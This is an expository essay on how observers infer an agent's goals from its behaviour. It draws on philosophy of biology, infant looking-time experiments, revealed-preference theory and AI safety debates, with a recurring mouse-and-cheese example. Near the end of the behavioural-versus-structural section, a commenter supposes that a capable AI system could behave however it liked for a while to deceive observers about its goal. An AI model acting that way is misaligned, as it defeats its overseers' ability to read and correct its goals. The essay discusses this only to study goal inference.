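# Inferring an Agent's Goals from Its Behaviour

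## What an observer does when attributing a goal

To attribute a goal to a system is to claim that its behaviour is directed at some outcome, and did not merely happen to produce it. A standard example in recent work is a mouse that runs through a maze and reaches a piece of cheese. Most onlookers will say that the mouse was after the cheese, although they saw only that it moved about and ended up next to it. Biologists and philosophers argued in the mid-twentieth century over what would justify claims of this kind, often about migration, growth and the regulation of body temperature. Researchers who study animal behaviour still disagree about which species act on anything like a desire. Machine learning researchers have taken up the problem because a trained system may come to pursue something that nobody programmed into it.

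The remark about the mouse combines three questions: whether it has a goal at all, which goal it has, and how strongly its behaviour is directed at that goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, separate the second question from the third. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a system's goal from its behaviour, whereas their measure evaluates how well the behaviour fits a given candidate goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times in ten may have the same goal as one that always does. Strength is also different from skill. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that comparing a system with an ideal pursuer tends to confuse being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. For example, a mouse with a blocked nose could be strongly directed at cheese but very bad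 at finding it.

### Outcomes a system causes and outcomes it aims at

Nobody thinks a ball rolling down a hillside is trying to reach the valley floor, but its behaviour has two features that seem to indicate a goal. It reaches the floor from any point on the slope, and it continues down if someone nudges it aside. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directedness by roughly these features. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, recounts that Nagel had to add a condition to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, and doubts that any definition of this type can exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each system it includes, and allow for goals that a system never reaches.

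Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Nothing could reduce the flow of water better, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe by accident. The ball similarly rolls downhill whether or not that leads to the valley floor, and a low ridge across the slope is enough to strand it. A mouse that meets a low wall on its way to the cheese, by contrast, may back up and go around it.

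The same distinction applies to the effects of the mouse's own run. The mouse also warms the air in the corridor and frightens a beetle, perhaps just as reliably as it gets the cheese. An observer who says that eating the cheese is the goal needs a reason to treat it differently from frightening the beetle.

### The terms, applied to the mouse

A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour is directed at bringing about or keeping, such as the mouse eating the cheese. The cheese is the *goal-object*, the thing the goal concerns, and eating is the *goal-relation*, the relation to the cheese that the mouse works to establish. Two mice can have the same goal-object but different goal-relations, if one eats cheese and the other hoards it. The *means* are the acts and intermediate states that lead to the goal, such as turning left at the first junction. A mouse that turns left only as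 a means should stop turning left once doing so no longer leads to cheese.

A *belief* is what the mouse takes to be true, for example that the cheese is on the left. Beliefs and goals jointly produce acts, so an observer can explain the same act by different combinations of the two. Running left is equally consistent with wanting the cheese and believing it is on the left, and with wanting to avoid the cheese and believing it is on the right.

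A *disposition* is a tendency that a thing can have without showing it. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. The most important kind here is the *conditional action disposition*, a tendency to perform some act if certain conditions hold. The mouse may be disposed to climb if the corridor is closed, even on a day when the corridor is open.

MacDermott and colleagues use a small example that illustrates the formal terms. A mouse starts in the middle of a grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees which side it is on before moving left or right. The mouse's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation it can meet, written π(d | s) for a move d when the cheese is at s. One possible policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. A *utility function* assigns a number to each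 outcome, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The expected utility of the 0.8 policy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, compared with 1 for a mouse that never misses and 0 for one that moves at random. The utilities represent what the mouse pursues, but nothing in its head needs to correspond to them. Doubling both utilities would represent the same goal.

An *intervention* is a change, such as moving the cheese, that the observer makes to the situation to see how the agent responds. Intervening lets the observer choose which combinations of conditions to test instead of relying on those that happen to occur.

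### Why one success proves little

In that grid, a mouse that moves at random gets the cheese half the time, and so does one that always turns left. One success is therefore weak evidence that the mouse is seeking the cheese. Ten successes with the cheese always on the left don't distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse from one that always turns left, since both would succeed every time. One trial with the cheese on the right is more useful for telling them apart than all ten, because only the cheese-seeking mouse would turn right.

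Rajcic and Søgaard consider extreme cases of this. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese. Every move the mouse makes now ends in the same place, so its arrival there is no evidence of what it wants. Or suppose there is no cheese in the maze. Then no route is better than any other for getting cheese, and a mouse searching for it may behave just like one that is only wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero to any goal that a system cannot affect, which seems to handle this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze. On that reading, the score is zero because of the maze, and the mouse may or may not want cheese.

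An agent's goal is as hard to infer from failure as from success. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but its crouching is also consistent with waiting for a bird. The natural way to distinguish the two is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. So an observer who attributes a goal to the cat is also making claims about situations that never occurred.

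Suppose that, just as a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would have arrived with salmon, which the cat much prefers. The cat would have ignored the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. Tugby uses cases like this to argue that having the goal cannot consist in the truth of simple conditionals such as "if a mouse appeared, the cat would catch it". Such conditionals can still be good evidence that the cat has the goal.

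Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into an experiment. Their mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and there is ice on the floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese either when the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left:

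$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should switch to the left. Changing the ice is more revealing. If the experimenter keeps q at 0.9 and lowers p to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way. Left is again the better choice, at 0.70, so a mouse that is after the cheese should set off away from where the cheese probably is. A mouse that simply walks towards the smell of cheese looks the same to an observer until the ice changes, but it will not make this switch.

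The test works only if the mouse can find out about the change, for example over repeated trials. If the experimenter secretly alters the ice for a single run, a wrong choice shows only that the mouse did not know about the change.

Even a thermostat fails this test, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat as an agent only when it is considered together with the process that created it, since designers who knew the heater would cool the room would have built something else. Readers who think a thermostat plainly aims at a temperature will find this too strict. They disagree with Kenton and colleagues about which changes a system has to cope with, and the thermostat's behaviour does not settle that.

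*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI risk, describes two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One works out its best move from the rules by searching through the possible continuations, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player still plays perfectly, but the table is useless. An observer who describes a player as trying to win is predicting what it will do in the new game, and that description is true only of the searching player.

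### What an attribution reports

Suppose the observer has run every trial that time allows and concludes that the mouse was trying to get the cheese. There are two broad views of what that conclusion is about.

On one reading, an observer who attributes a goal to the mouse is reporting a fact about how it is organised inside. Okasha thinks this is the most promising way to defend goals as an objective feature of the world. He proposes that the goal is represented by an inner state that helps to cause the behaviour, for instance because the system compares the represented state with the actual one and acts to close the gap. On this account, a salmon can be heading for its native stream even if the stream has dried up. Nagel had objected that nobody can see the inner programme that supposedly makes a process goal-directed. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes something goal-directed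 with how people can tell that it is.

Anyone who holds this view has to accept that observers can be badly wrong. Okasha's example is *Portia*, a hunting spider that makes long detours around obstacles and loses sight of its prey on the way. This looks like planning, but experiments indicate that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision. The view also requires inner states that Rajcic and Søgaard doubt are always there. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow, in which case part of what makes cheese the goal lies outside the mouse. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on the brains of mice, which found a code for progress through a task where one might have expected a representation of the goal. Tugby explores a form of realism that doesn't require an inner picture of the goal, in which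 goal-directedness is a real property of a system, a kind of power, and the truths about what the system would do follow from it.

The other view is that attributing a goal to an agent means only that it is useful to describe the agent that way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes this view, and holds that treating the mouse as wanting cheese is justified because it helps us predict what the mouse will do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several attributions can be equally good, and that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well somebody's model fits the system. Okasha gives a reason to take the view seriously even in biology. People see purpose in things from an early age, often where there is none, and a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis may have little in common beyond seeming purposeful to us.

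"Useful" can mean two different things, however. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* points out that a goal may be the best available model because the observer knows so little about the system, or because the goal predicts the system's behaviour very accurately. People explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions until Darwin offered a better theory. Attributions of the first kind, like this one, should fade as knowledge grows. But if assuming that a mouse wants cheese keeps predicting what it does on ice, behind walls and in mazes it has never seen, the success of those predictions is a fact about the mouse as well as the observer, and the two views are closer than they first appear.

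### Behavioural or structural?

In an online debate among AI safety researchers, one participant argued that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour alone. On this view, two systems that would behave identically in every environment they could meet are equally goal-directed, even if one of them is an enormous lookup table. The participant reasoned that people care about goal-directedness because it helps predict whether a system will be safe and useful, which depends only on what the system does.

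Critics objected to the inference. One replied that anger helps to predict whether somebody will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may act differently because one of them is tired, and it would be odd to conclude that anger is a pattern of punching. Another observed that goals might cause behaviour, in which case safety could depend on behaviour alone without goals being a matter of behaviour. The proponent conceded that the argument probably failed but still held the conclusion.

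AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searches through many possible continuations of a game and picks moves that do well in them. One of its parts, the value network, judges positions without searching, and a critic noted that it plays very good Go by itself. It would be hard to tell from their play that the full program and the value network work differently, but knowing the difference is very useful for predicting what each will do in positions nobody has yet seen.

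This is a strong case for looking inside, but it does less to show that goal-directedness *is* something inside. If the two programs would play differently in some unseen position, then their complete behaviour differs, and the proponent had appealed only to complete behaviour. Separating the two views requires systems that behave identically in every situation, such as a lookup table that lists the right move under every possible change of rules. The critic answered that nobody will ever meet such a thing, and that we should not change concepts meant for real systems to fit it. On the critic's view, any two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically would be doing much the same thinking.

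In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, the proponent calls the earlier argument confused and grants that checking a system for goal-directedness probably requires knowing its structure. The proponent still argues that it helps to know first which behaviours are in question, because even a purely structural definition would constrain how a system behaves. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* treats the behavioural and structural notions as parallel, the first based on prediction and the second on how a system represents and uses its goal.

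A commenter on the restatement raised the harder problem that a capable system could behave however it liked for a while, for instance to deceive. The reply was that the system would eventually have to pursue its goal in order to achieve it. This is plausible, but it puts no limit on how long the observer might have to wait.

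## Which objects the system selects

The simplest behavioural evidence about a system's goal is what it chooses when it has alternatives. Suppose a maze has cheese at the end of its left arm and a slice of apple at the end of its right arm, and a mouse keeps going left. That alone doesn't show whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or just going to the left arm. To find out, the observer swaps the cheese and the apple and lets the mouse run again. If it now goes right, it has followed the cheese, but if it still goes left, it has followed the location, as some trained artificial agents do.

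Suppose the observer considers only those two hypotheses, and on either one the mouse sticks to its rule on 90% of runs. After the switch, a run to the right has probability 0.9 if the mouse follows cheese and 0.1 if it follows the place, so each run to the right multiplies the odds in favour of cheese by nine.

The observer puts the apple in the cheese's old place to help distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that seeks any food. If that place were empty, both would follow the cheese. Other possibilities need further changes to the test. A mouse that still goes left might be repeating a turn instead of returning to a place. The observer can check this by letting it in from the opposite end, where reaching the same arm takes the opposite turn. A mouse that follows the cheese might be avoiding the apple, since both hypotheses predict the same run.

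### How infants interpret a reach

The best-known version of the switch test is used on observers. In 1998 the developmental psychologist Amanda Woodward used it to test whether infants take a reach to be aimed at an object. An infant watches an actor repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear and a ball, until the infant loses interest. The toys then change places. In some test trials the actor reaches along the old path to grasp the new toy, and in others along a new path to grasp the old toy. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so looking longer when the actor reaches for the new toy suggests that they took the earlier reaches to be about the toy rather than the movement.

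Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy, and five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern. In one of Woodward's controls, an inanimate object about the size of the actor's arm touched the toy instead, and nine-month-olds did not show the pattern. In another, six-month-olds showed the pattern for a human hand but not for an inanimate object with finger-like parts that closed around the toy. A further control ruled out that infants were reacting only to how the hand hid part of each toy.

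Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, repeated the basic experiment with sixteen 12-month-olds, a doll and a toy truck. The infants again looked longer when the actor switched toys, especially in the first pair of test trials. They liked looking at the doll more than the truck, but those who had seen the actor reach for the doll still looked longer when she reached for the truck. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe how other researchers have extended the method to agents that pick the object up or move their whole body towards it.

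Results are less clear for infants too young to reach for objects. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, describe two findings that seem to conflict. Infants come to expect reaches towards particular objects after practising with "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys, yet under some conditions they have such expectations without any practice. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that three-month-olds could learn to attribute either an object or a place as the goal, depending on which they had seen the agent pursue, which is roughly what a good observer of the mouse should do.

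A related result has also failed to replicate. In a 2012 experiment by Cannon and Woodward, 11-month-olds watched a hand stop partway through its reach. An eye tracker showed that they then looked towards the familiar toy in its new place, as if predicting the reach. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this in two laboratories. One ran five experiments with 144 12-month-olds, beginning with an animated fish and ending with a close copy of the original hand videos. The other tested 104 participants, who were 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. In every experiment, the infants looked along the old path rather than ahead to the familiar toy.

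These results don't directly contradict Woodward's, because looking longer after an event is different from predicting it. An infant who hadn't predicted where the hand would go could still find it odd when the hand grasped the new toy. But the results do weaken the claim that infants use the goals they attribute to people to predict what those people will do. Psychologists also dispute how much looking times reveal about infants' expectations.

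### Why a second object matters

Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, found that five-month-olds pass the switch test even when the agent is a box that appears to move by itself. In another version, the box at first had only one object to approach. When a second object appeared at test, the infants looked about equally long whichever one the box approached.

This is puzzling, because repeatedly approaching the same thing seems like a clear sign of a goal. Luo and Baillargeon explained that the infants did attribute a goal to the box but made no prediction because they didn't know whether it would prefer the new object. *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, a study of seven-month-olds watching someone reach for a toy egg, gives the same reasoning: the person might have reached for the egg only because nothing else was there. The study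 also uses the one-object version as a control. If infants looked longer at the new object just because they associated the hand with the egg, they should do the same when the egg had been alone.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, thought this explanation would make goals nearly useless for prediction. If you see one person chase another into a crowd, you expect the chase to continue even though you don't know how the chaser feels about anybody in the crowd. Hernik and Southgate proposed instead that infants in the one-object version had never attributed a goal. With two objects, the agent's action is selective as well as repeated, and perhaps infants rely on the selectivity.

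If so, some other sign of a goal should make up for the missing second object. Hernik and Southgate showed nine-month-olds an animated red block that went around a wall to reach a single target. The wall's width varied between trials, and the block's detour changed to match. The target then moved to the other side, and a new object took its old place. Two control groups saw similar detours that were unnecessary because there was no wall or the wall was too short. Each group had 16 infants.

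| What the infants had watched | Mean looking time, new object | Mean looking time, old object | Infants who looked longer at new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detour that the wall made necessary | 10.76 s | 7.38 s | 12 of 16 |
| A detour with no wall | 5.10 s | 5.99 s | 7 of 16 |
| A detour wider than the short wall required | 7.55 s | 9.72 s | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who had seen a necessary detour looked reliably longer when the block went to the new object. They knew nothing about the block's preferences, so infants can't need to know an agent's preferences to expect it to stick to its goal. However, the groups are small, and the comparisons with the two control groups gave p-values of 0.038 and 0.048, so I would not rely heavily on the exact pattern. Hernik and Southgate also credit a reviewer with another explanation. Infants in the one-object version may have attributed a broad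 goal to the block, to approach *an* object, and the necessary detour may have led them to attribute a narrower one, to approach *this* object.

The dispute is about what infants infer, not whether they are right to infer it. On the second question, the original caution about preferences seems sound. A mouse that takes a detour to reach a piece of cheese, the only food in the maze, is probably after the cheese, but it might abandon it as soon as somebody puts down peanut butter. Expecting the mouse to stay with the cheese is a reasonable bet, but the detour doesn't show that it prefers cheese to a food that wasn't there.

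The infants in several of these experiments attributed goals to things that had none. The red block was an animation, and the experimenters made the box move. Even the human actor was following a script, and would have reached for the other toy if the script had required it. The experiments are evidence about which cues people use from early in life. An observer has to run the switch test on a particular mouse to learn whether it is following the cheese.

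### How broad is the goal-object?

A mouse that passes the switch test has followed the cheese, but its goal-object might be this particular piece, any piece of cheddar, any cheese, or anything edible that smells stronger than apple. Spaepen and Spelke give the example of a man reaching for a toothbrush. His reach looks the same whether he is at his bathroom sink, where he wants only his own toothbrush, or in a shop, where any toothbrush of the right type would do.

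Researchers tested how broadly 12-month-olds interpret a reach. In one experiment, an actor reached for a doll when a truck was also available. Both toys were then replaced, out of sight, with a different doll and a different truck. The infants looked longer when she reached for the new truck, which suggests that they expected her to go for a doll. If they had thought she wanted the original doll in particular, they should have had no expectation about which new toy she would choose. A separate experiment confirmed that infants could tell the two dolls apart and the two trucks apart.

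The result was more surprising when the actor chose between two toys of the same kind. She always reached for the same one of two dolls, or the same one of two trucks. After the toys changed places, the infants looked about equally long whichever one she reached for. Spaepen and Spelke wondered whether the infants had lost track of which toy was which, so they repeated the experiment, keeping the toys in view while they changed places, and got the same result.

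Spaepen and Spelke note that adults would probably interpret this differently, although they did not test adults. An actor who wanted just any doll should sometimes have taken the other one. Infants may also be able to interpret the actor's goal more narrowly than the experiments revealed, because they saw the actor reach for one object in one place every time. The results also do not show how broad infants' interpretations could be. A doll differs from a truck in being a doll, in resembling a person and in not being a vehicle, so infants might have accepted a boat, or even a chair, as a substitute for the truck.

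The observer of the mouse can use substitutions to narrow down the possibilities:

- Replace the cheese with another piece cut from the same block. If the mouse takes it just as readily, the goal-object is not that individual piece.
- Replace cheddar with Swiss. If the mouse ignores it, the goal-object is narrower than cheese in general, provided the mouse is hungry and has noticed it.
- Offer odourless yellow wax in one arm and white cheese in the other. If the mouse keeps going to the wax, its colour matters more than anything that makes cheese food.

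It also matters whether the observer offers the substitute alone or next to the original. Suppose the mouse always takes cheddar when Swiss is available. It might want only cheddar, or it might want any cheese and like cheddar best. Offering Swiss alone can distinguish these, because a mouse that wants only cheddar should leave it. Offering a single object can therefore help show what the mouse will accept, though it gives little information about what the mouse prefers.

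Substituting one object for another tests only the properties that differ between them. If every piece of cheese in the experiment is both fatty and salty, the mouse's choices can't show whether it is after the fat or the salt.

### What a choice from a menu shows

Economists have a formal theory for inferring preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy, without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it. If somebody buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they prefer the bundle they bought. This approach became known as *revealed preference*.

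It needs choices to be consistent. Suppose a consumer buys bundle *x* at prices *p*, and a different bundle *y* at prices *p′*. Samuelson's condition is

$$p \cdot x \ge p \cdot y \quad \Rightarrow \quad p' \cdot x > p' \cdot y$$

where *p · x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*. In words, if the consumer could have afforded *y* when buying *x*, then *x* must have been too expensive when they bought *y*.

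For example, suppose a mouse gets food by pressing a lever. On the first day it has 10 presses, and each piece of cheese requires 2 presses and each seed requires 1. It chooses 3 pieces of cheese and 4 seeds, which uses all 10 presses, although 2 pieces of cheese and 5 seeds would have required only 9. The next day it has 12 presses, and each piece of cheese requires 1 press and each seed requires 2. It chooses 2 pieces of cheese and 5 seeds, which uses all 12 presses, although its earlier bundle would have required only 11. The mouse chose each bundle when it could have had the other, so no fixed strict ranking of the bundles fits both choices. Its tastes may have changed, it may have made a mistake, or it may not care which bundle it gets.

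The same condition applies to choices from a simple menu. If the mouse picks cheese when apple is available, it should never pick apple when cheese is available. Economists later proved that if choices from every pair and every triple of options meet this condition, a single ranking accounts for all the choices. But the ranking is only comparative, so a mouse that picks stale cheese over chilli may not want either. And if the mouse never noticed the chilli, its choice is no evidence of how it ranks the two.

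In the switch test, a mouse that always goes to the left arm chooses inconsistently if the options are described as cheese and apple, because it picks cheese before the switch and apple afterwards. The same choices are consistent if the options are described as the left arm and the right arm. Consistency therefore depends on how the observer describes the options, and the observer has to decide which description to use.

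The economist Amartya Sen argued that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent without reference to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or the norms she follows. He used examples of good manners to show this. Suppose a guest likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. She has chosen small over medium and medium over small, which violates the consistency condition, even though she isn't confused about what she is doing.

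A natural reply is that the options were described badly. Taking a medium slice when it is the largest on the plate differs from taking one when a larger slice remains. Both of the guest's choices follow from a single ranking if she ranks "medium, not the largest" above "small, not the largest", and both above "medium, the largest".

This seems right about the guest, but the same approach can make any agent's choices look consistent. Suppose the observer includes the whole menu in the description of each option, so that "cheese when the alternative was apple" and "cheese when the alternatives were apple and seeds" are different options. Then no option appears on two menus, and no two choices can conflict. Whatever the mouse picks from each menu, the observer can rank it above the others on that menu and call the mouse consistent. A ranking built this way fits every pattern of behaviour, including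 random choice, and the observer can't use it to predict what the mouse will pick from the next menu.

A redescription is worth accepting when it makes a prediction that could turn out false. The host can test whether the guest is avoiding the largest slice by adding an even larger one. If she is, she should now take the slice she previously left. If she just likes medium slices, she should keep taking the medium one.

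## Which relation to the object it is trying to bring about

When a mouse follows cheese from one arm of a maze to the other, an observer can tell that it is after the cheese, but not what it wants to do with it. The mouse might want to eat the cheese, store it, keep other mice away from it or tear it to pieces, and it would start with the same run in each case. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, make this point with a person who reaches for a tap. If the water is off, she probably wants to turn it on, and if it is running, she probably wants to turn it off or adjust the flow. Because one act has many outcomes, an observer often needs the context to identify the goal.

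An observer can guess from the context which relation to the cheese the mouse is trying to bring about. To check the guess, the observer has to see what happens once the mouse gets to the cheese.

### Where the behaviour stops

If a mouse is trying to bring about some relation to the cheese, it should stop once the relation holds and start again if something undoes it. It should also stop if someone else brings the relation about.

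| What the mouse wants to do with the cheese | It should stop when | It should start again when | A substitute that should also stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | It is full | It gets hungry | A meal somewhere else |
| Hoard it | The cheese is in its store | Somebody empties the store | Somebody else fills the store |
| Guard it | No rival is near | A rival approaches | A screen that keeps rivals out |
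| Destroy it | Nothing is left of the cheese | New cheese appears | Somebody else dissolves the cheese |

Eating and destroying are easy to confuse, because both leave no cheese. The observer can tell them apart by dissolving the cheese behind glass, where the mouse can see it but not reach it. A mouse that wanted the cheese gone has nothing left to do, but a hungry one should start looking for more. To tell hoarding from eating, the observer can feed the mouse first. If it still drags the cheese home, it isn't trying to eat it right away.

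A mouse may also stop because it is tired or because a noise frightened it, so it helps to know what makes it start again. A tired mouse will resume after a rest, even though nothing about the cheese has changed. A mouse that is hoarding cheese and has filled its store should stay idle until someone takes some of the cheese away.

Some of these goals overlap. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now or to claim it now and eat it later, and whether it would still go for cheese it could only eat later. If it would, its goal doesn't require eating the cheese immediately, but it may still be hoarding the cheese only so that it can eat it eventually.

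### Goals reached once and goals kept up

A mouse can complete some goals, such as eating a piece of cheese, but others, such as keeping warm, are ongoing. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes a view that covers both kinds. The view draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, and identifies goal-directed systems by their tendency to seek, aim at or maintain some goal.

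If the mouse's goal is to maintain a condition, it may do nothing while that condition holds. A warm mouse just sits in its nest, and an observer can see its goal of staying warm only if something disturbs that condition, for example if the observer cools the nest. But remaining in a state is not enough to show that something has a goal. Bedau contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and only the woodpecker is goal-directed.

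Repeated behaviour can fit either a goal of achieving something or a goal of maintaining it. A mouse that eats every few hours may form a new goal of eating each time, or it may eat to keep its energy reserves above some level. If it eats sooner when an observer makes it burn more energy, that supports the second explanation.

### Approaching one thing or avoiding another

Avoidance is usually an ongoing goal, since a mouse never finishes staying away from a cat. It is hard to identify from a choice between two objects, because a mouse that always takes cheese over apple may just dislike the apple. The observer can test each food against an empty arm of a maze. A mouse that only wants cheese will choose the cheese over the empty arm, but should have no preference between the apple and the empty arm. A mouse that only dislikes apple will choose the empty arm over the apple, but should have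 no preference between the cheese and the empty arm.

The switch test with infants has the same ambiguity, since an actor who always reaches for the ball also always passes over the bear. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants’ representations of others’ goals*, removed this ambiguity by keeping one object on the stage throughout and replacing the other on every trial. For one group of seven-month-olds, a hand always picked up the object that stayed, so it did not consistently avoid any particular object. For another group, the hand always picked up the new object, so its choices were consistent only in avoiding the old one. Once the infants had lost interest, or had seen 14 trials, the hand broke its pattern. Feiman and colleagues repeated the avoidance version with 14-month-olds, and also ran a version for seven-month-olds in which hidden wires, rather than a hand, lifted the objects.

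| Age | What the infants had watched | Average extra looking when the pattern broke | Infants who looked longer at the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Hand always takes the same object | 6.17 s | 14 of 16 |
| 7 months | Hand always leaves the same object | −3.45 s | 4 of 16 |
| 14 months | Hand always leaves the same object | −0.34 s | 9 of 16 |
| 7 months | Every object but one rises by itself | 9.45 s | 14 of 16 |

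The infants expected the hand to keep taking the ball if it had always taken it, but not to keep leaving the ball if it had always left it. The younger ones looked longer when the hand left the ball again. Feiman and colleagues suggest that these infants may have taken the hand's single reach for the ball as a sign that it wanted the ball. The version with wires makes it unlikely that the infants had just ignored the object that stayed still. All 16 adults who watched videos of the experiment predicted that the hand would continue either pattern.

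The infants' bias towards approach is sensible for observers in general. Feiman and colleagues point out that the things an agent is not doing vastly outnumber the things it is doing. A mouse running to the cheese is also not running to the water bottle or the door, but this is not enough to conclude that it is avoiding them. To infer avoidance, an observer needs more evidence, such as the mouse taking a longer route to stay clear of an apple, or repeatedly coming up to it and turning back.

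Even in the design with a changing object, a hand that takes the new object every time may be avoiding the ball or seeking whatever is new. An observer testing a mouse could check which by pairing the apple with objects the mouse already knows well.

### Means and ends

Suppose the mouse presses a lever that releases cheese. To find out whether it is pressing to get the cheese, the observer can give it cheese without requiring a press. If it then stops pressing, the pressing was probably a means of getting cheese. Taping the lever down without releasing any cheese should not satisfy a mouse that wanted to eat.

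The observer can then ask the same question about the cheese. If the mouse loses interest in cheese after a large meal of seeds, it may have wanted the cheese only as food. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, give the example of a person who reaches for the coffee maker to get coffee, and wants the coffee because it contributes to her happiness. The observer can repeat the test up this hierarchy only as long as they can supply the next goal separately, which is easy with coffee but not with happiness.

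The result can mislead in both directions. A mouse that keeps pressing with free cheese at its feet may enjoy pressing, but it may also be acting from habit or have failed to notice the cheese. A mouse that stops may be sleepy after its meal, so the observer should check that it hasn't stopped doing everything else. The mouse may also value pressing both for itself and as a means to cheese, in which case free cheese should make it press less but not stop.

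An agent's goals may also not form a hierarchy with one end at the top. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe purposive behaviour as managing tensions within a heterarchy of goals, a structure in which no goal need rank above all the others. A mouse might explore to find food and eat to keep exploring. Giving it food would then stop some of its exploring, but food would not be the final end of everything it does.

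### When the movement is the goal

A mountaineer taken to the summit by helicopter would not have achieved her goal, because climbing was part of it. A dancer may not be trying to reach anything. Some psychologists had excluded such cases by requiring that a goal involve an effect on the surroundings. Schachner and Carey tested whether adults nevertheless treat a movement itself as the goal.

In their first experiment, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump and slide from side to side. For 26 of them, the scene also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that the same movements sorted the balls by colour. All 26 said that Tim was sorting the balls. Of the 102 who saw no balls or boxes, 50 said that he just intended to move in that way, and 33 gave him a goal outside the movement, such as reaching something high up.

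These answers matched what people expected Tim to do next. Of the 43 people who had named only the movement as his goal, 36 expected him to continue the pattern. Of the 26 who had watched the same empty scene but named only an outside goal, 15 did, about what guessing would produce.

The movement also had to look intentional. In a second experiment, Tim followed the same path while asleep on a machine that pushed him around, and none of 30 people said that moving was his goal. When he appeared to move by himself, 14 of 30 did. To test whether people were describing the movement only because they had no better answer, Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, which nobody could know. No one said it was his movements.

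A third experiment varied how well the path served an outside goal. Tim held a star, and there was a box with a star on it. When he only jumped towards the box, nobody in a group of 30 named the movement as his goal. When he jumped towards it and then away again, 10 of 30 did. With longer back-and-forth sequences, 12, 13 and 10 of 30 did, so adding repetition made little difference.

Schachner and Carey explain this as Bayesian inference, in which an observer combines how plausible each goal was beforehand with how well it predicts the behaviour. Any sequence of movements could be a goal, so there are many movement goals and each one is improbable. Suppose an observer gives probability 0.1 to the goal of reaching the box and 0.5 to movement goals as a whole, spread evenly over 1,000 routines, or 0.0005 each. If Tim heads straight for the box, that goal is 200 times as probable as the one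 routine that fits equally well. Now suppose he then jumps back, which somebody who wants to reach the box would do only once in 1,000 times. The weight of the box goal falls to 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, so the routine that matches his path, still at 0.0005, is now five times as probable.

The weakness of this inference is that it depends on which outside goals the observer thinks of. In each group of 30 people that saw Tim turn back, between 12 and 16 still found an outside goal, such as teasing the box. A mouse that runs in circles might be following a scent that humans can't smell. It might also have an inner-ear defect, which makes some strains of mice circle. In that case, circling is no more the mouse's goal than moving was Tim's when he was asleep.

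### Seeking something that isn't there

In an early cybernetics paper published in 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow described a goal as a final condition in which a system reaches a definite correlation with another object or event. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that they never defined "correlation", and took it to mean that the two things stand in some mutual relationship. Scheffler (1959) gave the example of a cat waiting at a mousehole. On Taylor's reading, the cat is trying to enter a relationship with a mouse, but Scheffler argued that it can be waiting for a mouse even if the hole is empty.

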